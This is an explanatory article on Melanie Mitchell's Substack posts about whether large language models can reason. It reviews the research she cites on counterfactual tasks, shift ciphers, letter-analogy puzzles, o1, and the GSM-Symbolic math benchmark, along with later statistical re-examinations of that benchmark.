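# Melanie Mitchell's Substack posts on whether large language models can reason

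## What Mitchell asks and what she means by reasoning

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, writes the Substack newsletter *AI: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. Since 2023, she has asked in several posts whether large language models (LLMs) can reason. An LLM is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text and then, usually, to follow instructions. LLMs solve math word problems and write working programs, but researchers disagree about how they do it.

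Mitchell came to the question from the study of analogy. As a doctoral student she worked with Douglas Hofstadter on Copycat, a computer model of how people make analogies, and she still lists abstraction, analogy-making and reasoning, in humans and machines, among her main interests. She says she is often called an "AI skeptic", a label she doesn't quite accept. She told Benjamin Riley, who interviewed her for *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (2026), that there are "die-hard AI haters, but I'm not one of them."

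### The posts

Mitchell first put the question in *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, in September 2023. She came back to it on 21 October 2024 in *The LLM Reasoning Debate Heats Up*, a month after OpenAI released o1, the first LLM trained to write out long working before it answers. *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* followed on 23 December 2024, just after the company announced o1's successor, o3. On 21 March 2025 Mitchell posted *AI learns to reason (or does it?)*, a pointer to a column she had written for the journal *Science*. *Do AI Reasoning Models Abstract and Reason Like Humans?*, of 6 October 2025, covers experiments by her own group, which Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) report in full in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*

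| Post | Evidence it weighs | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Step-by-step prompting; unfamiliar variants of familiar tasks | Nobody has yet demonstrated general abstract reasoning |
| October 2024 | Letter ciphers; school math problems with altered details | No consensus |
| December 2024 | o3's score on ARC, a set of abstract grid puzzles | Impressive, but whether o3 generalizes needs further tests |
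| March 2025 | How developers build models like o1 | Open, as the title suggests |
| October 2025 | o3 and two rivals on ConceptARC, a simpler set of grid puzzles | Accuracy alone can overstate or understate a model's abstract reasoning |

Two later posts address the question less directly. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* is mostly about how to test models properly. It is the written version of *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, a keynote Mitchell gave at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS on 4 December 2025. *On AI and "Jagged Intelligence"*, posted in June 2026, is a short notice about her Yale Review essay *Jagged Intelligence*.

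### Reasoning as abstraction

In the 2023 post, Mitchell calls reasoning "an umbrella term" that covers deduction (working out what must follow from premises), induction (getting from particular cases to a general rule), abduction (picking the most likely explanation), analogy, common sense and other systematic ways of solving problems. Reasoning often takes several steps of inference. It also typically requires abstraction, so someone who can reason about a problem can handle other problems of the same kind, including ones they have never seen. This is the part of the definition that all her later posts rely on.

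Mitchell's example is addition. A person who can reason about addition can solve 23 + 37 and any other sum. If that person also learns about number bases, they can quickly learn to add in a new base.

To add 23 and 37 in base 10, you add 3 and 7 to make ten, write 0, carry 1, and get 60. Base 8 has only the digits 0 to 7, so the procedure is the same except that you carry at eight instead of ten. There, 3 + 7 makes one eight with two left over, so you write 2, carry 1, and get 62. Someone who had only seen "23 + 37 = 60" many times would have no procedure to adjust, and would presumably answer 60 in both bases.

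Mitchell repeated this definition word for word in October 2024, when "what is reasoning anyway?" had become a common retort in the debate. It defines reasoning by what the reasoner can do and does not specify what has to happen inside a brain or a network. It also allows for mistakes, since people who understand addition still forget to carry. Because the definition covers several kinds of reasoning, a model might turn out to have a general method for addition but none for analogy, in which case "can LLMs reason?" would have no single answer.

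### Why it matters how a model gets its answers

Mitchell begins with the undisputed fact that LLMs get high scores on reasoning benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems meant to measure reasoning. The models may be reasoning abstractly, in the sense just given, or they may be relying on memorization, which covers both recalling text from the training data and matching a problem to a solution pattern from that data. Memorization is a plausible explanation because benchmark problems often resemble problems in the training data, and some are identical to them.

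Both explanations predict a high score on the benchmark itself, so a high score doesn't show which is right. They make different predictions about out-of-distribution tasks, meaning tasks that differ markedly from those in the training data. A model with a general method should do about as well on these tasks as on the benchmark, while a model that relies on memorization should do worse the further a task is from anything in its training data.

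Mitchell writes that if LLMs have robust general reasoning, that strengthens the case that they are a step toward "trustworthy general intelligence". If they mostly memorize, a good benchmark score is a poor guide to how they will do on a new problem, and people who deploy them because of such scores will be surprised by how they perform.

The worry about memorization rests largely on data contamination, the presence of test questions or near copies of them in a model's training data. Mitchell's starkest example comes from Horace He, an undergraduate researcher at Cornell, who examined the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4 on a set of programming challenges. It solved 10 out of 10 problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and 0 out of 10 published afterwards. The sample is tiny, and the later problems may have been harder, but recall would produce this drop, which is hard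 to reconcile with a general skill at programming. A model can also piece together an answer from similar questions and answers in its training data. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, calls this "approximate retrieval", a term Mitchell adopts in her keynote post.

Mitchell says that how much a model's reasons matter when its answers are right depends on the situation. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), she brings up AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting the structure of proteins. Nobody knows what statistical associations it relies on, but they seem to work. A mathematical proof is likewise correct or incorrect however the model came up with it. In the same article, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI finds it more productive to talk about what the models can do than why they can do it. That position is reasonable for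 mathematics and code, but much weaker for medical or legal questions, where no program can check the answer and the user has to rely on the model's record with other questions. Mitchell has such cases in mind when she says "You want the right answer for the right reason".

### Where the argument is open to question

Mitchell acknowledged from the start that a model's success need not come entirely from reasoning or entirely from memorization. Her 2023 post draws on work by Wu and colleagues that used counterfactual tasks, which are variants of familiar tasks that need the same reasoning but are probably rarer in the training data. Wu and colleagues concluded that memorization and reasoning "can co-exist in a continuum", and Mitchell agrees. A weaker version of her concern remains, which is that the more of a model's success comes from memorization, the less it will carry over to unfamiliar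 tasks.

By October 2024 she had a finer set of options to offer, from a paper by Akshara Prabhakar, Thomas Griffiths and R. Thomas McCoy. They describe four ways in which a model could appear to reason, and each predicts a different pattern of errors. Applied to addition, they would look roughly like this:

- With memorization, the model does best on sums that are common in its training data.
- With probabilistic reasoning, it does best when the correct answer is a likely piece of text.
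- With symbolic reasoning, it follows exact rules and never gets a sum wrong.
- With noisy reasoning, it follows roughly the right rules but may slip at any step, so long sums go wrong more often than short ones.

A noisy reasoner's accuracy drops on harder problems even though it has a general method, as a tired person's does in long addition. A falling score alone is therefore weak evidence of memorization, and you also need to know which problems the model got wrong.

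People also do better with familiar material. Psychologists call these differences "content effects", and one group of AI researchers has argued that LLMs show the same ones. Mitchell replies that humans can, at least in some cases, reason independently of content if they have the time and the incentive. This is true, but it means that she is holding LLMs to a standard that people meet only some of the time.

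A model can also fail a variant for reasons unrelated to its reasoning ability. Psychologists distinguish competence, having an ability, from performance, showing it on a particular test. Mitchell's keynote post gives the classic example of Jean Piaget, who noticed that babies under about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and inferred that they don't know the toy still exists. Many later researchers think the babies do know, but forget to look or can't coordinate the movements. For language models, she cites a 2024 paper by Hu and Frank, in which several fairly small models assigned probabilities to sentences in a way that showed a grasp of grammar, but did badly when explicitly asked to judge whether sentences were grammatical. A model that gets a base-8 sum wrong might likewise have misread the instruction about the base.

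Performance can also exceed competence. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell describes a student who has memorized a textbook solution and is lost when the teacher changes the problem slightly. She calls this "performance without competence", which is roughly her 2023 hypothesis about LLMs in psychologists' terms.

The most serious difficulty is knowing what counts as out-of-distribution, and I think it is also the one that has grown most since 2023.

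Companies train their models on enormous amounts of text, and outsiders don't know what it includes. In the same interview, Mitchell was asked whether AI systems still fail to transfer their skills to new domains. She said she didn't know how to talk about transfer for something "trained on everything", especially in a field like mathematics. The question came up because of the unit distance problem, Paul Erdős's puzzle about points in the plane, which an OpenAI model solved in May 2026 by combining two areas of mathematics in a new way. The model can't have recalled the solution, because nobody had found one before. It may have recombined known techniques on a vast scale, and Mitchell is happy to call that creative, though she would like to know how many wrong approaches it tried first. Neither of the two explanations from 2023 describes this case very well.

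### Chain of thought and reasoning models

Much of the evidence in the posts involves chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer. In 2022 Wei and colleagues at Google Research found that they could get LLMs to produce such steps by putting worked examples in the prompt. Suppose an example says that a shelf holds 4 boxes of 6 pens and someone takes 5 pens, so 4 × 6 = 24 and 24 − 5 = 19. The user then asks how many eggs are left if there are 3 trays of 8 and 2 eggs break. The model imitates the layout, writes 3 × 8 = 24 and 24 − 2 = 22, and answers 22. This kind of prompting greatly improved accuracy on many sets of math and commonsense problems.

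Mitchell points out that writing the examples takes effort and that the user often has to know how to solve the problem already. A later paper avoided both drawbacks by replacing the worked example in the prompt with one sentence, "Let's think step by step." This also raised scores substantially on several benchmarks, and when Mitchell wrote about it in 2023, nobody had a definitive explanation of why.

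Written steps that look a lot like reasoning don't settle whether a model is reasoning. The model could be following a memorized solution pattern line by line, and the steps it writes may not reflect the process that produced its answer. Wei and colleagues also left open whether the network is really reasoning.

*What's going on inside so-called "reasoning model" LLMs* (2025) quotes Mitchell's *Science* column, which describes a reasoning model as an ordinary LLM that its developers have trained further to produce long chains of thought without any special prompt. An ordinary LLM goes more or less straight to its answer, while a reasoning model first does a good deal of extra computation on each new problem.

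### Her conclusions in 2023 and 2024

Mitchell ended the 2023 post by saying that whether LLMs have general abstract reasoning abilities "still needs to be systematically demonstrated". This puts the burden of proof on people who claim that LLMs have these abilities, but it doesn't say that LLMs lack them. In October 2024 she wrote that "there's no consensus about the conclusion!" Many papers showed what looked like sophisticated reasoning, while many others showed models relying too heavily on memorized patterns and making mistakes on out-of-distribution problems. It remained to be seen whether this would hold back models like o1. She asked for careful experiments on robustness, which means keeping the same accuracy when a problem changes in ways that shouldn't matter.

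Two months later, in the post on o3, she wrote more specifically that a good test should measure whether a system can handle variations on a task, then variations on the underlying concept, and then the same concept in different domains and at different levels of complexity. For addition, the test might start with new numbers, move to a new base, and end with a story problem that never mentions adding.

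## Counterfactual tasks and ciphers: does rarity in the training data matter?

In *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, Mitchell gives two early pieces of evidence that LLMs do better with material that is common in their training data. One is Horace He's test of GPT-4 on old and new programming problems. The other is a study by Razeghi and colleagues, in which GPT-style models with known training text were much better at arithmetic when the numbers were common in that text.

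GPT-4 may have seen the whole problems in He's test, together with their solutions. The arithmetic result is subtler, because a model can do better with common numbers even if it has never seen the particular sum. Razeghi and colleagues concluded that an evaluation of reasoning is hard to interpret unless it takes the training data into account, which outsiders can't do for GPT-4. Counterfactual tasks are a way round this problem because researchers can usually tell which version of a task is more common in the data, even though they may not be able to count how often each one occurs.

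### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took eleven tasks and changed one of the usual conditions in each, while trying to keep the two versions equally hard. A model might fail the new version because it missed the instruction, so they added comprehension checks. For addition in base 9, they asked the model which number comes after a given one.

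One of the tasks was to work out what a short Python program prints. Python numbers the items of a list from 0, so in the list "orange, banana, apple", item 1 is "banana". Wu and colleagues invented a language called ThonPy, which is identical to Python except that it counts from 1. In ThonPy, item 1 is "orange" and item 3 is "apple", while asking Python for item 3 produces an error. With a prompt to think step by step, GPT-4 got 73.5% of 113 programs right in Python and 24.8% in ThonPy. (Mitchell's post describes the Python score as very high, which is generous.)

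GPT-4 had mostly understood the new rule, since it answered 90.9% of the very simple ThonPy questions correctly. But with a 9% error rate per lookup, a program that looks up ten list items would be right only about 39% of the time, so accumulated slips may explain part of the gap.

The chess result is harder to explain away. GPT-4 judged whether 400 four-move openings were legal, once with the ordinary set-up and once with the knights and bishops swapped. White can normally start by moving a knight from g1 to f3. After the swap, that move is illegal because the knight starts on f1 and can't reach f3 in one move. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Yet it made no mistakes when Wu and colleagues asked where the knights and bishops stood after the swap.

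Addition is the most informative task for judging the effect of rarity itself, because Wu and colleagues tried several bases. GPT-4 got 98.2% of two-digit sums right in base 10, 74.0% in base 16, 60.2% in base 8, 56.5% in base 11 and 38.6% in base 9. Base 9 is much closer to base 10 than base 16 is, but hardly anyone uses it, whereas programmers use base 16 all the time.

One result from the same experiment favors the models. When the prompt included sixteen worked examples, accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. Wu and colleagues stress that a gap remained. Still, GPT-4 couldn't have memorized the answers to all the other sums from sixteen examples, so it must already have had much of the procedure and needed help to apply it.

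They conclude from patterns like these that memorization and reasoning lie on a continuum. Models that did better on the ordinary version of a task usually did better on the altered one too, which suggests some shared skill. But when the sums grew from two digits to four, accuracy fell to 83.4% in base 10 and to 14.6% in base 9. A model using a general method should lose about as much accuracy in both bases, whereas one that had memorized many base-10 results would lose less in base 10.

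Wu and colleagues concede that they couldn't guarantee the counterfactual tasks were as easy as the originals. Base 11 has an extra digit, for example, and there may be no objective way to say how much harder that makes the arithmetic.

### Probable and improbable answers

LLMs learn mainly by predicting the next word, which is called autoregression. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) therefore expected LLMs to favour likely text even in tasks where likelihood is irrelevant.

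Reversing a list of words is such a task. *The LLM Reasoning Debate Heats Up* gives two examples from the experiment. One list, which begins "time. the of climate political", reverses into an ordinary sentence about a decision and the political climate. The other reverses into "Yet with there be also another may sons, letter." The procedure is the same for both, and a person could follow it without understanding the words. GPT-4 reversed 97% of the lists correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 53% when it wasn't.

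This looks like a bias toward fluent English, which helps or hurts GPT-4 depending on whether the right answer is fluent. Plain recall doesn't explain the results, because GPT-4 had probably seen neither the scrambled lists nor most of the answers.

McCoy and colleagues also found that performance depended on how common the task was. They used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12, since people use it to hide spoilers and puzzle answers. GPT-4 correctly decoded a shift-13 message as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," but when the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

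That wrong answer is good English, so both effects may have contributed to it. Across many sentences, GPT-4 decoded with 51% accuracy when the answer was probable and 13% when it was improbable.

### Errors in the cipher, step by step

To find out where the errors in ciphers come from, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tested every shift from 1 to 25. Their four hypotheses, given above for addition, make these predictions for ciphers:

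| Hypothesis | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| Symbolic reasoning | 100% at every shift |
| Noisy reasoning | Lower at shifts that need more steps |
| Memorization | Highest at shift 13, the most common one online |
| Probabilistic reasoning | Higher for common words than for nonsense strings |

Suppose a model reasons noisily, decoding each letter by moving one place at a time, and each move succeeds with probability 0.99. The alphabet wraps around, so the model can go whichever way is shorter. At shift 23, for example, it can move forward 3 places instead of back 23. A seven-letter word at shift *n* then takes 7 × min(*n*, 26 − *n*) moves, and the chance of getting them all right is 0.99 to that power.

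At shift 3 the word takes 21 moves and comes out right about 81% of the time. At shift 13 it takes 91 moves and comes out right about 40% of the time, and at shift 23 accuracy is back to 81%. The 0.99 is only for illustration. A different value would change how far accuracy drops, but it would still be lowest at shift 13.

Prabhakar and colleagues asked GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 to decode seven-letter words written in a shift cipher. The prompt showed how to decode a short example one letter at a time. GPT-4 averaged 32% with those written steps and scored zero at most shifts without them. Accuracy was lower in the middle of the range of shifts than at the ends, as expected from noisy reasoning, but it jumped at shift 13, where it should have been lowest.

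Another possible reason for a peak at 13 is that GPT-4 sometimes moved letters in the wrong direction. At shift 13 this doesn't change the answer, because moving 13 places forward or back leads to the same letter.

The detailed results for common words make that explanation unlikely for most of the peak. GPT-4 wrote out all the letters correctly for 26 of 100 words at shift 4 but only 16 at shift 13, so its written work got worse with more steps. Its final answers improved, from 53 right at shift 4 to 70 at shift 13. In 55 of those 70 cases, it had written at least one wrong letter but still ended with the right word. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that at shift 13 the model can also go straight from the coded text to a memorized answer.

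Common words are also easier to guess from a garbled decoding. With nonsense strings such as "xcbrouw", GPT-4 got 26 of 100 right at shift 13 and 8 of 100 at shift 4. So GPT-4 is also biased towards probable text, and Prabhakar and colleagues describe chain of thought as noisy reasoning influenced by both memorization and probability.

They ruled out purely symbolic reasoning, even though GPT-4 could do the arithmetic. When they turned the letters into numbers and posed the same problem as a number sequence, it was nearly perfect. It had a procedure that would have solved the cipher but didn't reliably apply it to letters. Mitchell found these results intriguing but noted that they came from a single task, and she hoped to see similar studies of other tasks.

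### Analogies in made-up alphabets

Mitchell's experiments use the kind of letter puzzle she built the program Copycat to solve. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people say i j k m, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 scored higher than the average for a group of students on most problems of this sort. They took this as a sign that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in LLMs.

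Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, gave people and GPT models the same puzzles in fictional alphabets. Suppose e and m swap places. Then m follows d and e follows l, so a b c d changes to a b c m, and i j k l should change to i j k e. A solver that uses the ordinary alphabet will get this wrong. Other puzzles replaced the letters with symbols in a stated order.

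Lewis and Mitchell extended the work later that year in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). People solved 75.4% of the simplest puzzles across all the alphabets, and GPT-4 solved 45.2%. People did about as well with strange alphabets as with the normal one, while the GPT models got worse, especially with symbols. GPT-4 could nearly always name the letter before or after a given one in a fictional alphabet, so it hadn't simply failed to understand the set-up.

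Lewis and Mitchell also tested grids of digits with one missing entry. Replacing the digits with symbols barely changed GPT-4's accuracy, which went from 81.0% to 79.2%. Moving the blank from its usual place in the bottom right corner cut accuracy to 47.7%, although people did slightly better. Unfamiliar symbols evidently don't always lower GPT-4's accuracy, and it is hard to predict which changes will.

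In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2025), Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the letter puzzles test counting as well as analogy. A solver has to work out how far apart letters are in an unfamiliar alphabet, and LLMs are bad at counting along a list. They used an alphabet from Hodel and West's *Response* (2023), an earlier critique of their work, and included puzzles in which letters move two places instead of one. GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the puzzles, but it did about as well as people when it could write and run code.

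An earlier version of the paper, by Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), shows how GPT-4 solved one of these problems. In the fictional alphabet, q a h v changed to q a h m, and GPT-4 had to change k w b f in the same way. It wrote a program that looked up each letter's position and found that v was number 15 and m number 17. It then moved f two places on and correctly answered k w b t. Nobody had told it to use code or that positions mattered.

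This is good evidence that GPT-4 could find the rule once it had the positions. Ten puzzles that extended a sequence by skipping a letter also support this. GPT-4 solved only the one in which it used code to measure the gap. Results were nearly identical with a new alphabet, so the model is unlikely to have seen the answers.

Lewis and Mitchell weren't persuaded. They argue that a solver doesn't need to know that b is the sixth letter of an alphabet to see which letter follows it, and that the puzzles were meant to test whether the solver understands "next" in a new ordering. They add that turning letters into numbers helps less with some types of puzzle, such as those where the solver has to repair a wrong letter in a sequence. In the 2024 version of the reply, GPT-4 with code matched none of the official answers to 20 puzzles of this type, though 16 of its answers followed some other valid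 rule.

Lewis and Mitchell found that GPT-4 could name the next letter almost every time. When Webb and colleagues showed it two letters no more than two places apart and asked for the distance, it was right only 10.8% of the time. GPT-4 could apply a relation that the prompt named but was poor at recognizing one from an example. The underlying disagreement is whether that recognition is part of the analogy, as Lewis and Mitchell treat it, or preparation for it, as Webb and colleagues do.

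The reply makes the letter puzzles much weaker evidence that GPT-4 can't reason by analogy at all. It doesn't show that GPT-4 reasons by analogy as flexibly as people do, since the model needed a tool to match them. Difficulty with counting letters also doesn't explain why moving a blank in a grid of digits should matter.

### Do people do any better?

Mitchell had answered the objection about content effects by saying that people can set familiar content aside if they have time and incentive. She could check this claim because people took the letter puzzles too.

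The results support her on the simplest puzzles, where human accuracy hardly changed across alphabets. Harder puzzles added a further change, such as doubling every letter in the second string or reversing its order. With one such change, people averaged only 35.8%, compared with 27.1% for GPT-4, and people's accuracy dropped substantially when the alphabet consisted of symbols. So people's accuracy can also depend on content, at least in a half-hour online study.

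Lewis and Mitchell suggest that people overcome their biases by reflecting on their own thinking, which they say the AI systems of the time largely couldn't do. Wu and colleagues similarly guess that people might do worse on the altered versions of the tasks when rushed, but not with plenty of time to reason and revise. If time to deliberate makes the difference, a reasoning model should depend less on familiar material than GPT-4 did.

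### What changed with o1

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested this by giving some of their earlier tasks to o1-preview, the first version of o1. It did much better than the older models, especially on rare versions of tasks. For instance, it scored 99.9% when forming acronyms from the second letter of each word, compared with 100% when using the first letter.

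But a difference can't show up when a model gets nearly everything right, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. They had o1 sort lists in which every word began with *i*, which forced it to compare later letters. It now did substantially better at sorting in alphabetical order than in reverse. With ciphers, it handled shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the answer was probable text, but did better with 13 when the answer was less probable.

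The probability of the answer alone still made a large difference. On ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. Even 47% was far above GPT-4's 13% on improbable sentences, so extra deliberation helped a great deal but didn't remove the bias toward probable answers.

OpenAI hid o1's chains of thought but disclosed their length, which gave McCoy and colleagues a second measure of difficulty. The model generated more text before giving improbable answers. It also generated far more for the unusual acronyms than for the ordinary ones, though it got almost all of both right. In sorting and two other tasks, however, it generated about the same amount for the common and rare versions.

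McCoy and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the bias survived. A reasoning model still produces its chain of thought word by word, so likely text may have an advantage at every step. The model may also compare several chains and select one whose answer looks more plausible. They suggest that components that don't use probabilities, such as a module that runs Python code, might help. Code did help GPT-4 with the letter puzzles.

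o1-preview is now more than two years old, so its scores are a poor guide to how large these effects are in current models. Its results do show how to look for them. If a newer model gets every shift cipher right, that won't establish that rarity has stopped mattering until someone has tried it on ciphers hard enough for it to make mistakes.

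## Apple's GSM-Symbolic: altered school mathematics problems

The third paper Mitchell discussed in *The LLM Reasoning Debate Heats Up* used ordinary school math rather than ciphers or made-up alphabets. Its problems come from GSM8K, a benchmark of over 8,000 grade-school word problems that need only the four basic arithmetic operations. GPT-4 and Claude 3 both got about 95% of them right, but the benchmark is public and popular, so the models may have seen the test questions in training.

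A team based mostly at Apple therefore turned 100 of the questions into templates, with blanks for the names and numbers (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024, *GSM-Symbolic*). In one question there are 62 toys, of which 31 are building blocks, 8 are stuffed animals, 9 are stacking rings and the rest are bouncy balls. The number of bouncy balls is 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14. A variant might have 255 toys, with 60 blocks, 45 animals and 30 rings, so the answer becomes 120, but the steps are the same. This is a milder change than in the counterfactual tasks, because all the usual rules still apply.

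Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 variants of each question, which gave them 50 tests of 100 questions. They gave these tests to 25 models, from small ones that anyone can download to GPT-4o and o1-preview. Every prompt included eight worked examples.

They built a second set, GSM-NoOp, by adding to each problem a clause that sounds relevant but shouldn't affect the answer. ("No-op" is short for "no operation".) The table gives the percentage of questions that some of the models got right.

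| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 11.2 |

### New names and numbers

GPT-4o's accuracy hardly moved when the names and numbers changed, and o1-mini's went up slightly. Most of the smaller models lost several points. Changing only the names affected accuracy less than changing the numbers. Scores also varied between sets of 100 variants. For Phi-3.5-mini, the best and worst sets differed by about 15 points.

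GPT-4o can't have relied on memorized answers to the original questions, or its score would have collapsed. It could still have used memorized solution patterns. A model that has learned "subtract the parts from the total" will solve the toy problem with any numbers, so this part of the test doesn't distinguish such a pattern from a general method.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made some problems longer. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. They added a lower rate of $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which reduces the price to $24, and then a 25% discount on bills over $10, which reduces it to $18. With two extra clauses like these, Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy fell from 82.1% to 44.8% and GPT-4o's from 94.9% to 88.0%, while o1-preview scored 94.0%, slightly better than on the shorter variants. The longer problems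 are harder, so you would expect some decline even from a model that reasons but makes random errors.

### The kiwi problem

In the best-known example from GSM-NoOp, a boy called Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are slightly undersized. The question is how many kiwis he has in all.

The five smaller kiwis still count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and the much weaker Llama3-8B correctly worked out that he picked 88 on Sunday, but then subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

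In another problem, Liam is buying school supplies, and the task is to find what he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90, which is what Liam would have paid last year.

Every model did much worse on these problems. Phi-3-mini's accuracy was more than 65 points lower than on the original benchmark. GPT-4o's accuracy was about 32 points lower than on the ordinary variants, and o1-preview's was about 15 points lower.

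Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to help some of the models with better examples in the prompt. They gave the models either eight solved variants of the same question without the extra clause or eight solved problems in which the right solution ignored such a clause. Neither set helped Llama3-8B or Phi-3 much, although the solved variants helped a few weaker models a lot. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to turn statements into operations, so that "discount" means "multiply" whatever the context. They hypothesize that current LLMs can't reason logically and instead imitate the reasoning steps in their training data.

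### How Mitchell presented the results

In October 2024, Mitchell noted that changing the names and numbers in the problems made only a minimal difference to the best models, such as GPT-4o, but that even these seemed "remarkably susceptible to being fooled" by irrelevant information.

Skeptics greeted the paper as proof that "the emperor has no clothes", while people with more faith in LLMs thought better prompts might fix the problem. Mitchell replied that when LLMs did well on the original benchmark without special prompting, many people called it proof of emergent reasoning and didn't ask for tests of robustness. Her complaint about a double standard is fair, but it isn't evidence about whether better prompts would work.

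She also pointed out that Apple hadn't tested any people. She guessed that such changes would affect many people too, but that people, perhaps unlike LLMs, can overcome the bias by thinking carefully. She and Lewis suggest the same about the letter puzzles.

Mitchell used the kiwi problem again in her June 2026 Yale Review essay, as an example of how AI systems do extremely well "until, often unexpectedly, they don't." She mentions only the finding about irrelevant clauses there, which is the stronger of the two. She dates the research to 2025, when the paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR, but the models tested are from 2024 or earlier.

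### How much of the first finding is chance?

A score on 100 questions is a rough measurement. Suppose a model has an 88% chance of answering each question correctly. Its score will have a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.88 × 0.12), or about 3.2 points, so it could get 82 on one test and 91 on the next with no change in its ability.

Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov made this argument in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2024). They checked which drops were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. Only three of the 25 models did significantly worse with new names and numbers, and one did significantly better. They also found weak evidence of an overall decline when they analyzed groups of models together.

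Ivanova and colleagues also noticed that the altered problems could be harder. In the toy problem, the original answer was 14 bouncy balls, but Apple's template only allowed answers between 85 and 200. They measured how often Phi-3.5-mini makes mistakes in sums of different lengths, and used this to estimate its chance of getting all the problem's arithmetic right. The estimate was 82.1% with Apple's ranges and 86.6% with smaller ranges that included the original numbers. The 4.5-point gap is most of the 5.9 points that Phi-3.5-mini lost in Apple's test, though it comes from a single template. For Llama3-8B the gap was under one point.

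Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote in its solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the altered problems. Over four steps, that difference would lower the model's score by about two points, but the score fell by nearly eight. So bigger numbers probably don't explain the whole drop, at least for this model.

In a later version of the paper, Apple's researchers concede that their results aren't significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that a student who can do all grade-school problems and no high-school ones will always score 50% on a test with ten of each, so it would be misleading to treat each answer as a coin toss. Likewise, a model that truly understands a problem should solve every version of it that changes only the names, and Gemma2-9b didn't.

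This is a good way to measure robustness, because individual answers can change while the average stays the same. But a model that reasons but makes occasional mistakes would also fail the test. The result rules out perfect symbolic reasoning in Gemma2-9b, though few people would have claimed the model was capable of it.

### A second look at the small models

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the experiment in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* with 20 of the models, all free to download. Their statistical method accounts for some questions being harder than others and for the 50 variants of each question being closely related.

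Accuracy fell significantly in 8 of the 20 models. But testing 20 models at the 5% level would produce about one false positive on average even if no model had really got worse. After a correction for multiple tests, only Phi-2's drop, from 60.0% to 39.7%, remained significant.

Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the numbers in the altered problems tend to be larger across the whole dataset, not just in one template. When they accounted for this, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. They also asked the models to write a short Python program for each problem instead of doing the sums. Phi-2 then did slightly better on the altered problems than on the originals, so its trouble seems to have been mostly with arithmetic. For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the only explanation they could find was that the models were reproducing patterns from their training data.

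A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, and 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the altered problems. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the models faced the same 100 original problems. If those have easier numbers, every model will tend to do better on them.

The rerun also casts doubt on some of Apple's figures. Apple's table shows Gemma-7b falling from 50.0% to 25.6%, one of the three significant drops in the first re-examination. Długosz and colleagues got 48.0% and 47.7%. Apple's table also lists 25.6% for a different version of the model, so the figure may be a clerical error. Differences in software or model version could also explain the discrepancy.

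They didn't test GPT-4o or the o1 models, whose scores had barely fallen in the first place, and they left out the irrelevant clauses.

### Are the irrelevant clauses really irrelevant?

Ivanova and colleagues found that the second result, the drop on GSM-NoOp, was statistically significant for all 25 models.

Another possible objection is that the clauses may be ambiguous. People usually mention things for a reason, so a reader may take the mention of five small kiwis in a word problem as a hint that they don't count. One of Apple's problems is to find how much more ten loaves of bread cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". Apple's answer is $60, because the donation doesn't change the prices. o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and got $39, a reading that the word "if" encourages.

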